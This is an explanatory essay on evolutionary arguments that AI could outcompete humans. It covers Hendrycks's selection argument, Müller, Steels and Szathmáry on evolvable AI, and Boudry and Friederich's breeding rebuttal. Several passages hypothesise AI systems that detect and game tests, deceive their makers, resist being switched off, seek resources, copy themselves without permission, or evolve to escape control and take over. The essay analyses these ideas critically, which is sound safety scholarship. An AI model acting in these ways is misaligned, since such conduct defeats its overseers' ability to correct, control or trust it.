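# Could artificial intelligence outcompete human cognition in an evolutionary sense?

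## What it means for AI to compete with humans in evolution

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do with their minds, such as writing, planning or programming. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers think these systems could displace human beings much as one kind of organism displaces another. Others think the comparison is misleading. The disagreement is about populations over long periods, so a machine beating people at chess or in an exam does not settle it. The answer depends on which kinds of system multiply, what resources they depend on, and what happens to the people around them.

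Cognition is the natural point of comparison because humans owe their dominance to it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich write that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all living mammals. They attribute this to intelligence, especially collective intelligence, since humans are neither very strong nor very fast. Evolutionary writers use the term "cognitive niche" for the human way of living, which relies on causal reasoning, tools, language and cooperation.

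### Butler's two predictions

The question is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. The English writer Samuel Butler got a copy shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on machinery and evolution in the nineteenth century. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and made two predictions about it.

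He predicted that machines would one day dominate the earth. He thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He expected man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler also predicted that the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. If humanity died out, he wrote, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if they lost all their animals and all foreign trade at once, or worse.

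Butler's second prediction rests mainly on machines depending entirely on people, which he thought would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day very remote, but he noticed that human interest pushes towards it and that machines were already helping to make machines. Once machines can reproduce by themselves, his only remaining reason to expect kindness from them is his remark that they would be free of jealousy and avarice, for which he gave no argument.

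### Heredity, selection and fitness

Heredity, in the broad sense that matters here, is the tendency of offspring or copies to resemble what they came from. Selection is the faster spread of some variants because of the ways in which they differ from others. The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation:

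- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differing rates of spread: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as its members vary, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable. These conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance, he noted, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use.

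Philosophers have since found awkward cases, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. In one of them, selection leads two types to coexist, with no winner. Each type spreads whenever it is the rarer one, so the population settles at a stable mixture and stops changing, although the pressures on it continue.

Fitness is how fast a type spreads relative to others in a given environment. It doesn't measure merit, and we can't say which of two types is fitter without specifying the environment. Lewontin described an experiment that shows this, in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, replicate in a test tube. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without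 that substance, both doubled every minute. Starting from equal numbers and with enough raw material, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes in the first mixture, but would gain no lead in the second.

Philosophers usually treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains. A glass can be fragile and never break, and an organism can be fit and leave no offspring because of bad luck. This is the usual reply to the old objection that fitness is circular because, if "fitter" just means "leaves more offspring", then "the fittest leave more offspring" is empty. Fitness as a disposition depends on features of the organism and its surroundings that someone could in principle identify. Likewise, someone who forecasts that AI will prevail because it is fitter explains nothing until they say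 which features spread, and where.

Average numbers of offspring can also mislead, because growth compounds. The same entry compares a line that leaves two offspring every year with a line that leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two. After ten years the steady line numbers 1,024 and the fluctuating line 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady line, which is its size after nine years.)

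Evolution has no built-in direction towards intelligence. Boudry and Friederich trace many earlier predictions about machines to the belief that natural selection drives life towards ever greater complexity and intelligence, which would put machines next in line. They call this belief outdated, and the history of life supports them. An opinion article, Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, points out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after plants and animals evolved, and that some still do much the same things as before. Intelligence spreads where it helps the organisms that have it to multiply. A program that takes few resources to copy could well spread faster than a more intelligent one that takes many. Getting from "AI will be more intelligent than humans" to "AI will outcompete humans" therefore requires an argument about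 the environment.

### The Price equation

The Price equation expresses the change in a trait from one generation to the next as a sum of two parts. In words: the change in the average value of a trait, multiplied by average fitness, equals the part due to selection plus the part due to imperfect transmission. In symbols:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of offspring or copies it leaves, and W is the average of w. ΔZ is the change in the population's average value of z, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and the average of its copies. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over all individuals.

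For a trait that an individual either has or lacks, z can be 1 or 0, which is how *The general version of Hamilton's rule* scores the presence of a single gene. In a population of 100 software agents, half have some trait. Those with the trait leave three copies each and those without it leave one, so average fitness W is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 1.5, minus the product of their averages, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives 0.5. The transmission part is zero because every copy is faithful. Dividing 0.5 by 2 gives a change of 0.25, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 75%. If the same rates continue and each generation replaces the last, the numbers are as follows.

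| Generation | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 2 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 50 | 96% |

In the table, the number of agents without the trait stays at fifty, while their share of the population falls every generation. "Outcompete" can mean reducing a rival's share or eliminating the rival, and much confusion about AI comes from switching between these meanings. To eliminate the fifty, the growing type would have to take something they need.

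If one in three copies of the trait-bearing agents lacks the trait, the selection part is still 0.5, but the transmission part becomes −0.5 and the share stays at 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that a population in such a case undergoes natural selection but does not evolve, because biased transmission exactly offsets the selection. People can therefore influence how AI evolves either by choosing which systems get copied, which changes the covariance, or by altering the copies, which changes the transmission term.

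In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks (2023) observes that the Price equation does not refer to genetics or biology, and takes this as grounds for applying Darwinian reasoning to AI. The observation is correct, but it gives that step little support. As *Price's equation made clear* explains, the equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing. It holds for AI systems because it holds for any two collections of things in which members of one descend from members of the other. It does not identify which traits of AI will go together with frequent copying.

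### Niches, and competition between unlike things

A niche is the set of resources and conditions that a population needs to maintain itself. The concept matters here because AI systems and humans do not belong to one breeding population. Variants of AI systems can gain or lose share relative to one another, as in the table, but a share is hard to define between AI systems and people because a thousand new copies of a program do not by themselves take anything from anyone. AI systems and people compete only where they draw on a common resource, such as energy, land or paid work. Ecologists hold that two populations limited by exactly the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely, a result known as competitive exclusion. This does not rule out coexistence between populations whose limiting resources differ.

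The number of niches is also not fixed. Scientific American notes that major evolutionary innovations opened new niches without closing all the old ones. Some bacteria benefited from the arrival of animals by living in their guts. The article raises the hope that machines, which need neither oxygen nor organic food, might harvest the sun's energy elsewhere in the solar system and leave the Earth to people. That would depend on what the machines preferred. Their different needs alone would not ensure it, because machines that don't need oxygen may still want the land where people grow food.

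### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the claim that AI will outcompete humans comes apart into five premises:

1. AI systems form populations that vary and inherit.
2. Selection, rather than design, fixes their traits.
3. They need what humans need.
4. Their dependence on humans ends.
5. Nobody can stop the competition.

Of these conditions, variation and inheritance are the easiest to grant for AI systems. Many different systems exist, and developers build new ones by modifying old ones. Hendrycks adds that even a system trained from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Systems linked by copying or descent, such as a model family and its successors, can therefore be called an AI lineage. Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's conclusion but accept that AI development can satisfy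 Lewontin's conditions. They reply that the conditions are a bare minimum, and that a process can satisfy them while bearing very little resemblance to evolution in the wild.

Their reply bears on the second premise, about selection and design. Lewontin's three conditions can be met whether people or nature does the selecting. A breeder who removes every aggressive dog from the stock satisfies them, and so does a drought. Butler recognized the difference when he wrote that usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. The second premise therefore doesn't follow from the first. It needs separate evidence about how far developers choose the traits of their systems and how far rivalry between companies and between states determines those traits.

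The third premise, about niches, can be true to different degrees. Humans and AI could share only one necessity, in which case the outcome would depend on how scarce it became.

Butler's condition still describes the disagreement about dependence well. As long as machines need people to make and maintain them, a machine population that ruined its people would ruin itself. Hendrycks argues that selfish humans have to take other humans into account because they rely on them, and that AI systems would eventually be free of this constraint. Much of this argument depends on whether and when that happens. Even if the dependence lasts, it might be bad for people, since it gives machines a reason to keep humans but no reason to leave them in charge. Butler called the human condition under kind machines "domestication".

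Even Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global and economic coordination could stop natural selection among AI systems. Butler ended his letter by urging people to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if they could not, this proved that their servitude had already begun. That does not follow, because people can govern a thing they have failed to abolish, but he was right that growing reliance on machines makes them harder to stop.

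The argument fails if any of its five premises is false, but a similar outcome could still come about in other ways. For example, an advanced AI might deceive its makers without having gradually evolved to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside because such a catastrophe would not be Darwinian.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces the human participation on which economies, cultures and states depend. It requires fewer premises: those institutions have to stop needing people, which is a version of the fourth premise, and people have to fail to halt the change, which is the fifth. The AI systems need not inherit selfish traits or depend on the same resources as humans, and they could be exactly what their designers intended.

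Scientific American describes a scenario of nearly this kind, in which two states run on AI and their citizens no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every wish, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. Over time the second grows stronger and may take over the first. The competitors here are states, and the scenario doesn't require an AI that evolved a desire for power. Later in the scenario, the stronger state dispenses with its humans altogether. The article advises people to try to stay economically relevant, which amounts to keeping the fourth premise false.

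## The case that natural selection would favour AI over humans

Hendrycks imagines many AI systems, built for many companies and armies, and asks which of them would have the most influence after a long period of competition. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Careful developers could not prevent this by making their own systems altruistic, because less careful developers would build systems that spread faster. Unlike an older account of AI risk, in which a flaw in training gives one extremely capable system a goal that nobody intended, this argument would still hold if some developers got the training right.

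### Which AI systems would spread

The argument depends on there being many AI systems for natural selection to act on. If a single system went from incompetent to all-powerful overnight, it would have no rivals. Hendrycks thinks this is unlikely, because useful AI has so far come in many versions, and armies and advertising companies will keep wanting different things from it.

Imitation is enough for heredity, as in Hendrycks's example of web browsers. Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and turned to its newer browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's traits had spread to a competitor's product.

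Hendrycks expects AI systems to spread at different rates because several traits help a system multiply. One is usefulness, since people adopt what works. Another is seeming useful, which a system can do without being useful. People who train an AI reward answers they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken they reward it for agreeing with them. Being hard to switch off also helps. If two systems are otherwise equal, a company will sooner drop the one it can easily remove than the one its daily operations depend on. Finally, a system that acquires money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

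Hendrycks also argues that AI could evolve very fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. He writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. This depends heavily on what counts as a generation. A billion generations in an eighty-year life would require a new one every two and a half seconds, which is conceivable for programs that edit their own code. A company that releases a new model every three months would produce 320 generations in the same time.

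### How rivalry weakens human choice

Hendrycks argues that competition limits how selective people can be about which AI systems they copy, even though they build the systems and could in principle copy only the ones they approve of. Suppose two firms hand their business decisions to AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, as well as some things that are profitable but illegal. Hendrycks expects it to do better and firms that hold back to lose ground. That is plausible where lawbreakers usually escape punishment. Where they usually don't, an agent that misjudges its chances of getting caught will cost its owner more than it earns, so the outcome depends partly on how well governments enforce the law.

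Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching 200 million moves a second under explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It was stronger and could also learn other games, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Hendrycks notes that researchers who once talked about "designing" AI now talk about "steering" it. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It doesn't show AI becoming more selfish, and it is weak evidence that competition was the cause, since a stronger and more general program would have appealed even to researchers with no competitors.

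His military example shows the pressure of rivalry more directly. In it, commanders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat because the enemy will not refuse. They may well accept the risk. But if the enemy reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control, and neither side gains the advantage it sought.

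In an appendix, Hendrycks considers the objection that AI development is artificial selection, like dog breeding. He answers that people choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices mostly reflect competitive pressure. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. This reply makes his claim about natural selection easier to accept but less alarming. A market in which courts and customers punish dangerous products would also count as natural selection, and it would favour safe products, so whether competition erodes safety depends on what it rewards. Hendrycks himself gives the example of aviation, where manufacturers and airlines compete, American regulators must approve each new design, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years.

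### Selfishness without bad intentions

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads its bearer at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, and male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. Hendrycks cites an estimate that such killings account for a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made males care for every cub would soon become rare, because its bearers would leave fewer cubs of their own. None of this requires the lions to feel malice or understand their own fitness.

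This definition is broad enough that Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves people without work, even if the system has no concept of a human being. By the same standard, mechanical looms were selfish towards weavers. He also counts AI systems that help one another but not humans as selfish, because he is concerned with which information gets copied. Similarly, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but it promotes the genes it shares with the hive.

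So broad a definition makes the conclusion that AI will be selfish weaker than it sounds. An assistant that obeys every instruction meets the definition if it sells so well that firms dismiss their staff, even if it never deceives anyone or seizes power. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness does not always involve seeking power or preserving oneself, and notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators. Anyone who predicts that AI will deceive people therefore has to show that selection favours deception in the environment in question.

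### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Evolution has also produced a good deal of altruism, meaning behaviour that helps another organism reproduce but disadvantages the helper. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed. Worker ants never reproduce and spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that none would protect people from AI.

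Kin selection explains help between relatives. Biologists express it with Hamilton's rule, by which a tendency to help spreads when

r × b > c

Here c is what helping costs the helper, b is what the recipient gains, both in offspring, and r is relatedness: roughly, how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same heritable tendency. For full siblings r is one half. If helping costs one offspring and gains a sibling three, r × b is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the tendency spreads. For first cousins, with r at one eighth, r × b is only 0.375 and it does not. (Hendrycks words the condition the wrong way round, with the ratio of cost to benefit above relatedness when it has to be below. His conclusion survives the slip.)

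Relatedness (r) is close to zero between an AI system and a human, so no benefit to the human can make up for a loss to the AI. It is close to one between two copies of the same program, so selection favours helping a copy whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. Kin selection would therefore tend to favour cooperation among AI systems of the same lineage, but not with people. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we would not like AI to treat us as we treat cows.

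However, Hamilton's rule matters only where helping reduces the helper's fitness. As long as people decide which programs to copy, a program that helps them gets copied more often. Helping therefore increases the program's fitness, and no theory of altruism is needed to explain why it spreads. Kin selection would become relevant only after people had lost much of their influence over copying.

Direct reciprocity, the exchange of favours between individuals who meet repeatedly, has a similar logic. A favour is worth doing if the chance of a return, multiplied by the value of that return, exceeds what the giver loses. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems about as capable as people might have reason to cooperate with them on these terms. He expects people to have less of value to offer as AI improves, and compares our position then to that of ravens, with which humans rarely bother to cooperate.

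In indirect reciprocity the reward comes from third parties, who prefer to help individuals with a good reputation. Hendrycks treats it together with direct reciprocity and rejects it for the same reason, somewhat hastily. An AI system that cheated people might alarm other AI systems that dealt with it, and this could restrain it even if people had nothing to offer. This protection would be fragile, because it would work only if other AI systems took the treatment of humans as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. They might not, just as people who eat beef do not lose the trust of their friends.

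Group selection is the idea that selection sometimes acts on whole groups, so cooperation can spread because groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of humans and AI would lose to a group of AI alone unless the humans contributed something. Competition between groups also tends to make them crueller to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

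He considers the possibility that more intelligent systems would work out what is right and act on it, even if doing so did not improve their fitness. He points out that this would keep people safe only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and AI systems follow them. An AI that set out to maximize total pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them.

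Hendrycks argues persuasively that people cannot count on these mechanisms once AI has no use for people. But direct reciprocity and group selection would still protect people who had something to contribute, and human owners would keep selecting helpful programs. This part of his case therefore assumes that AI will stop needing people.

### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes several layers of protection, reasoning that each has weaknesses but they need not all have the same ones.

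Some of the protections concern how people train AI. A system could consult a simulated parliament in which different moral views have seats in proportion to their plausibility, so that no single view fully determines the outcome. But a capable system may learn to meet any training target only when it is being observed. Volkswagen, for example, fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests, so cars could pass a rule meant to select clean cars without being clean on the road.

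Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the system. A separate module, an "artificial conscience", would block immoral actions before the system took them, and researchers would develop ways to read a system's internal workings. He warns that even a system that reports its beliefs honestly could mislead people if it wrongly believed its plans were harmless. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that humans evolved self-deception because it makes them better at deceiving others.

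Cooperative AI systems, with human help, could also restrain any system that tried to dominate. Hendrycks calls such a group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Human foragers have kept would-be tyrants in check in a similar way, according to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. The arrangement fails if one AI system becomes stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems join forces against people. To discourage such an alliance, Hendrycks suggests making the systems' reproduction depend on humans, but he expects selection to work against this restriction because systems without it would be more efficient.

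He ends by recommending more research on safety, no legal rights for AI for the next several decades, and cooperation between companies and between states to remove the competitive pressure. By his own reasoning, cooperation matters most, because if a firm adds a conscience module or waits for inspections and its rivals don't take on the same burden, its systems will disappear.

### Evolvable AI

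The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published another version of the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions, the evolutionary changes in which separate units become parts of a new unit that is selected as a whole. The three define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They think it may soon emerge from robots, AI agents and AI that generates text and code.

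They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment, much as it does in the wild. Stuff, a technology magazine, reports that they think catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control.

The distinction bundles together two questions, who chooses and who copies. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, a paper about robots that evolve, separates them and so arrives at four kinds of system. Applied to software, its scheme might look like this:

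| | People choose which variants continue | People do not choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People do the copying | A company tests several models and copies the one it prefers | A hosting service copies any agent that can pay its own bills |
| Systems copy themselves | Programs multiply unaided, and people delete those they dislike | Programs multiply unaided, and those that find computing power persist |

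The breeder scenario is in the top left and the ecosystem scenario is in the bottom right. The firms in Hendrycks's argument do all the copying, but competition partly determines what they copy, so they belong somewhere along the top row. AI could therefore drift far from what people want before any program copied itself without permission.

In practice, it is difficult for a regulator to tell when a system has moved from one setting towards the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to regulate with until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole setup in which it operates.

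### Faster than biological evolution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see several reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms. One is that AI can inherit acquired traits. A copy of a trained AI model contains everything the original learned in training, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he developed at work. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such systems could improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful chance mutations.

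Another reason natural selection would favour AI is that it could acquire ready-made components. Bacteria can acquire working genes from other bacteria, even unrelated ones, through a process called horizontal gene transfer. Stuff explains that a language model might similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that provides them and add it to itself. A lineage could then gain in one step an ability that took a programmer years to develop.

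In the Price equation, both processes work through the transmission term, because the copies differ systematically from their parents. They could make change very fast, but they don't determine its direction. Developers, unlike dog breeders, can also use these processes to remove a fault by retraining a model, so that every later copy inherits the correction.

### Danger before human-level intelligence

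Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider it a mistake that much discussion of AI risk concerns a future threshold at which AI equals humans in every kind of thinking. They argue that one organism can harm or manipulate another without being cleverer. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it has evolved to manipulate and exploit the mammals it infects. Maarten Boudry, who rejects their conclusion, agrees with them in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence.

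The example shows that a simple replicator can do serious harm, but not that one could displace humanity. Rabies kills its victims but has not replaced mammals, which it needs to exist. A simple program that spread through the world's computers might likewise cause great damage while depending on people to keep those computers running.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three go further and argue that the danger requires no special circumstances, because AI and humanity share resources, and an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This is a prediction about the environment, and natural selection alone doesn't imply it. Bacteria, for example, are efficient self-replicators and have lived alongside humans for as long as humans have existed. For the prediction to come true, the population of programs would have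 to keep growing until it ran short of something that people also need, and people would have to fail to stop it before then.

### Why breeding AI may differ from breeding animals

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give a strong answer to the objection that humans have controlled the evolution of other species for thousands of years without coming to harm. Breeders selected animals and plants for traits, such as more milk or larger grain, that made no difference to human control over their reproduction. Domestic animals even became easier to control. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, as measured by standard tests called benchmarks, and that ability could help a system deceive people and escape their control.

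An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. A company trains 100 variants of a model, and 20 of them can tell when they are being tested. Unaware of this ability, the company picks the ten variants with the highest benchmark scores as the basis for its next generation. If the ability correlates with general cleverness, four of the ten might have it, doubling its share from 20% to 40%. In the Price equation, this is a positive covariance between the ability and the number of copies, even though the company chose only for scores.

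The argument depends on how closely evasiveness is linked to intelligence and on whether developers select against it. If only two of the ten had the ability, its share would have stayed at 20%. If the company had rejected any variant that behaved differently under test, the share might have fallen. Evolutionary theory doesn't predict how closely intelligence is correlated with evasiveness in AI, so this has to be measured, as researchers have begun to do in experiments on evolving agents.

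According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people. Systems that are better at planning and understanding other minds can use those skills to deceive, whereas breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. It is harder to infer that more intelligent systems would be more likely to deceive people, because a system may be able to do so and still not do it.

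Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue in *Reply to Boudry*, citing Hendrycks, that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their observable behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has about a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 independent tests without failing. If people then use it a hundred million times, they should expect about a hundred catastrophes.

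The same reply describes how a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, especially if it can also act on its own, and it might use that leverage to acquire more abilities. If it became able to make copies of itself with variations that later copies inherit, uncontrolled evolution could begin. The initial deception might come from ordinary training rather than evolution.

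### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it. They compare this to the way bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests to pesticides.

Drug resistance can spread quickly through a bacterial population. In a hypothetical population of a million bacteria, ten are resistant to a drug that kills 99.99% of the rest. After one dose, the ten resistant bacteria and about 100 ordinary ones survive, so the resistant share rises from 0.001% to about 9%. If the survivors multiply at equal rates until there are a million again, about 91,000 will be resistant. A second dose leaves those 91,000 and only about 91 ordinary bacteria. Nearly all the survivors are then resistant because the drug is so effective against ordinary bacteria.

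The comparison with natural selection fits AI best where programs already copy themselves. If people hunted down such programs and deleted all but the few that hid well, the next generation would descend from those few. The comparison fits a company's laboratory less closely, because a model that slips past a safety test multiplies only if somebody copies it. Even so, if the company discarded every model it caught deceiving its testers, it could be left with both honest models and skilled deceivers, and no easy way to tell them apart.

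Resistance also requires a resistant variant. If the original million had contained none, and none had arisen by mutation, a second dose given before the survivors could multiply would probably have killed them all. Imperfect control is therefore much safer over a small population with little variation than over a large and varied one. The three draw a stricter conclusion, that human control over the reproduction of AI must be central, absolute and complete. No real institution meets that standard, so it matters that lesser measures can still reduce the risk.

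### From faster spread to harm

Evolutionary theory predicts that any heritable trait that gets AI systems copied will tend to spread. Strong selection for obedience would produce obedient AI by the same process that Hendrycks expects to produce deceptive AI.

The direction of natural selection matters at least as much as its intensity, and so does the relation between the things that evolve and the people around them. Hendrycks holds that intensity is the only remaining question, because selection is certain once Lewontin's conditions are met. But he comes close to granting the importance of these other factors when he explains why most things that evolve do not threaten humanity. Car designs are not agents, political parties cannot exist without people, and most other organisms do not compete strongly with us. He thinks AI could be an exception, as an agent that can do without humans and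 competes with them for what they need.

Lewontin's conditions leave open whether AI has agency, is independent of people, and competes with them for the same resources. Agency is the easiest to find evidence for, since companies are building AI to act on its own. Independence and competition are harder to establish, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mostly assume the competition. Their agreement with Hendrycks adds less support than it might seem to, because they rely on his paper for part of their case against breeding. Boudry and Friederich dispute an earlier step in the argument. They think that people still set the direction of selection, and that AI under such control is more likely to become tame than selfish.

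## The case that people breed AI and can keep it tame

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets. He then predicts selfish AI from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich agree that this "blind" selection tends to favour selfishness, because an instinct to stay alive and gather resources helps almost any organism leave descendants, but a breeder's selection favours whatever the breeder wants. They don't mind calling breeding a form of natural selection, as long as nobody infers the character of a bred population from that of a wild one.

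### How Darwinian AI development is

They describe the difference with a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places every evolving population in an imaginary "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately members reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some cases are marginal. Empires grow at different rates but don't have offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying, so they don't evolve.

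How closely AI development resembles breeding depends partly on where AI's variation comes from. In organisms, variation comes from copying errors and from the reshuffling of genes in sex. Copying errors are rare. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one per ten billion DNA letters copied in organisms such as plants and animals. They criticize Hendrycks for not saying whether AI would vary through similar errors or through deliberate changes by designers. The second seems far more likely. Computers can check a copied file against the original, so copying adds almost no variation. Models differ mostly because of choices about design, data and training, and because of chance events during training.

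Developers also borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that when innovations pass freely between lineages, the lineages mix and natural selection weakens. This is one of their weaker arguments. Bacteria also exchange genes, as the two acknowledge, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but a trait that gets systems copied can spread by borrowing as well as by descent.

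A better reason to distinguish AI from wild populations is that AI can change in larger steps. Blind evolution mostly moves by small steps, because a large random change usually does more harm than good and every intermediate form has to survive. Engineers can make large changes because they partly understand what the changes will do. Aircraft designers, for example, have used knowledge of aerodynamics as well as trial and error. Developers can also drop a line of models that is turning out badly and start again from another design.

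Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. It can influence both which variants people try and which they keep, and they think the choice of which to keep has the larger effect. If a breeder produced variants at random but kept only the gentle ones, the population would still become gentle.

### Control over reproduction

According to Boudry and Friederich, biologists most often define domestication as human control over which animals breed. A population that escapes and breeds by itself has gone feral. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich judge that AI systems are still domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

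People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone, or stop it from breeding, so the population evolves away from selfishness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove AI systems that show signs of deceit or seeking power, so that systems with these traits leave fewer copies. But control over breeding makes AI only as safe as the people in control want it to be. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI for lethality would fully control its reproduction while making AI that was both domesticated and dangerous.

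Some biologists doubt that domestication requires human control. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out that 76% to 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. People also did not necessarily choose the traits they now value. Larger grains raise crop yields, but measurements of ancient grain suggest that larger grains evolved because seedlings competed with one another in the conditions farming created. The wild ancestors of chickens were drawn to dry rice farming, and more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate chickens. Lord and colleagues therefore define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made environment. They call a population domestic if it can no longer maintain itself outside such an environment.

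If they are right, the tameness of dogs is weaker evidence of what deliberate breeding can achieve. By their definition, something that depends on people can also be domestic even if people don't control it. A program that copied itself without permission would still be domestic as long as it needed data centres that people built and ran. It could still be hard to remove, just as free-living dogs and cats thrive despite intensive efforts to cull or sterilize them.

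### Breeding in a competitive market

Hendrycks mainly answers the breeding comparison by arguing that competition determines the breeders' choices. Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can produce results none of its participants intended, but they deny that it has to select for dangerous products, because what sells depends on customers, regulators and courts. Hendrycks himself offered aviation as a case in which competition and safety went together. Boudry and Friederich explain that airlines competed on safety because passengers cared about it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, serious security failures at the airline came to light, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

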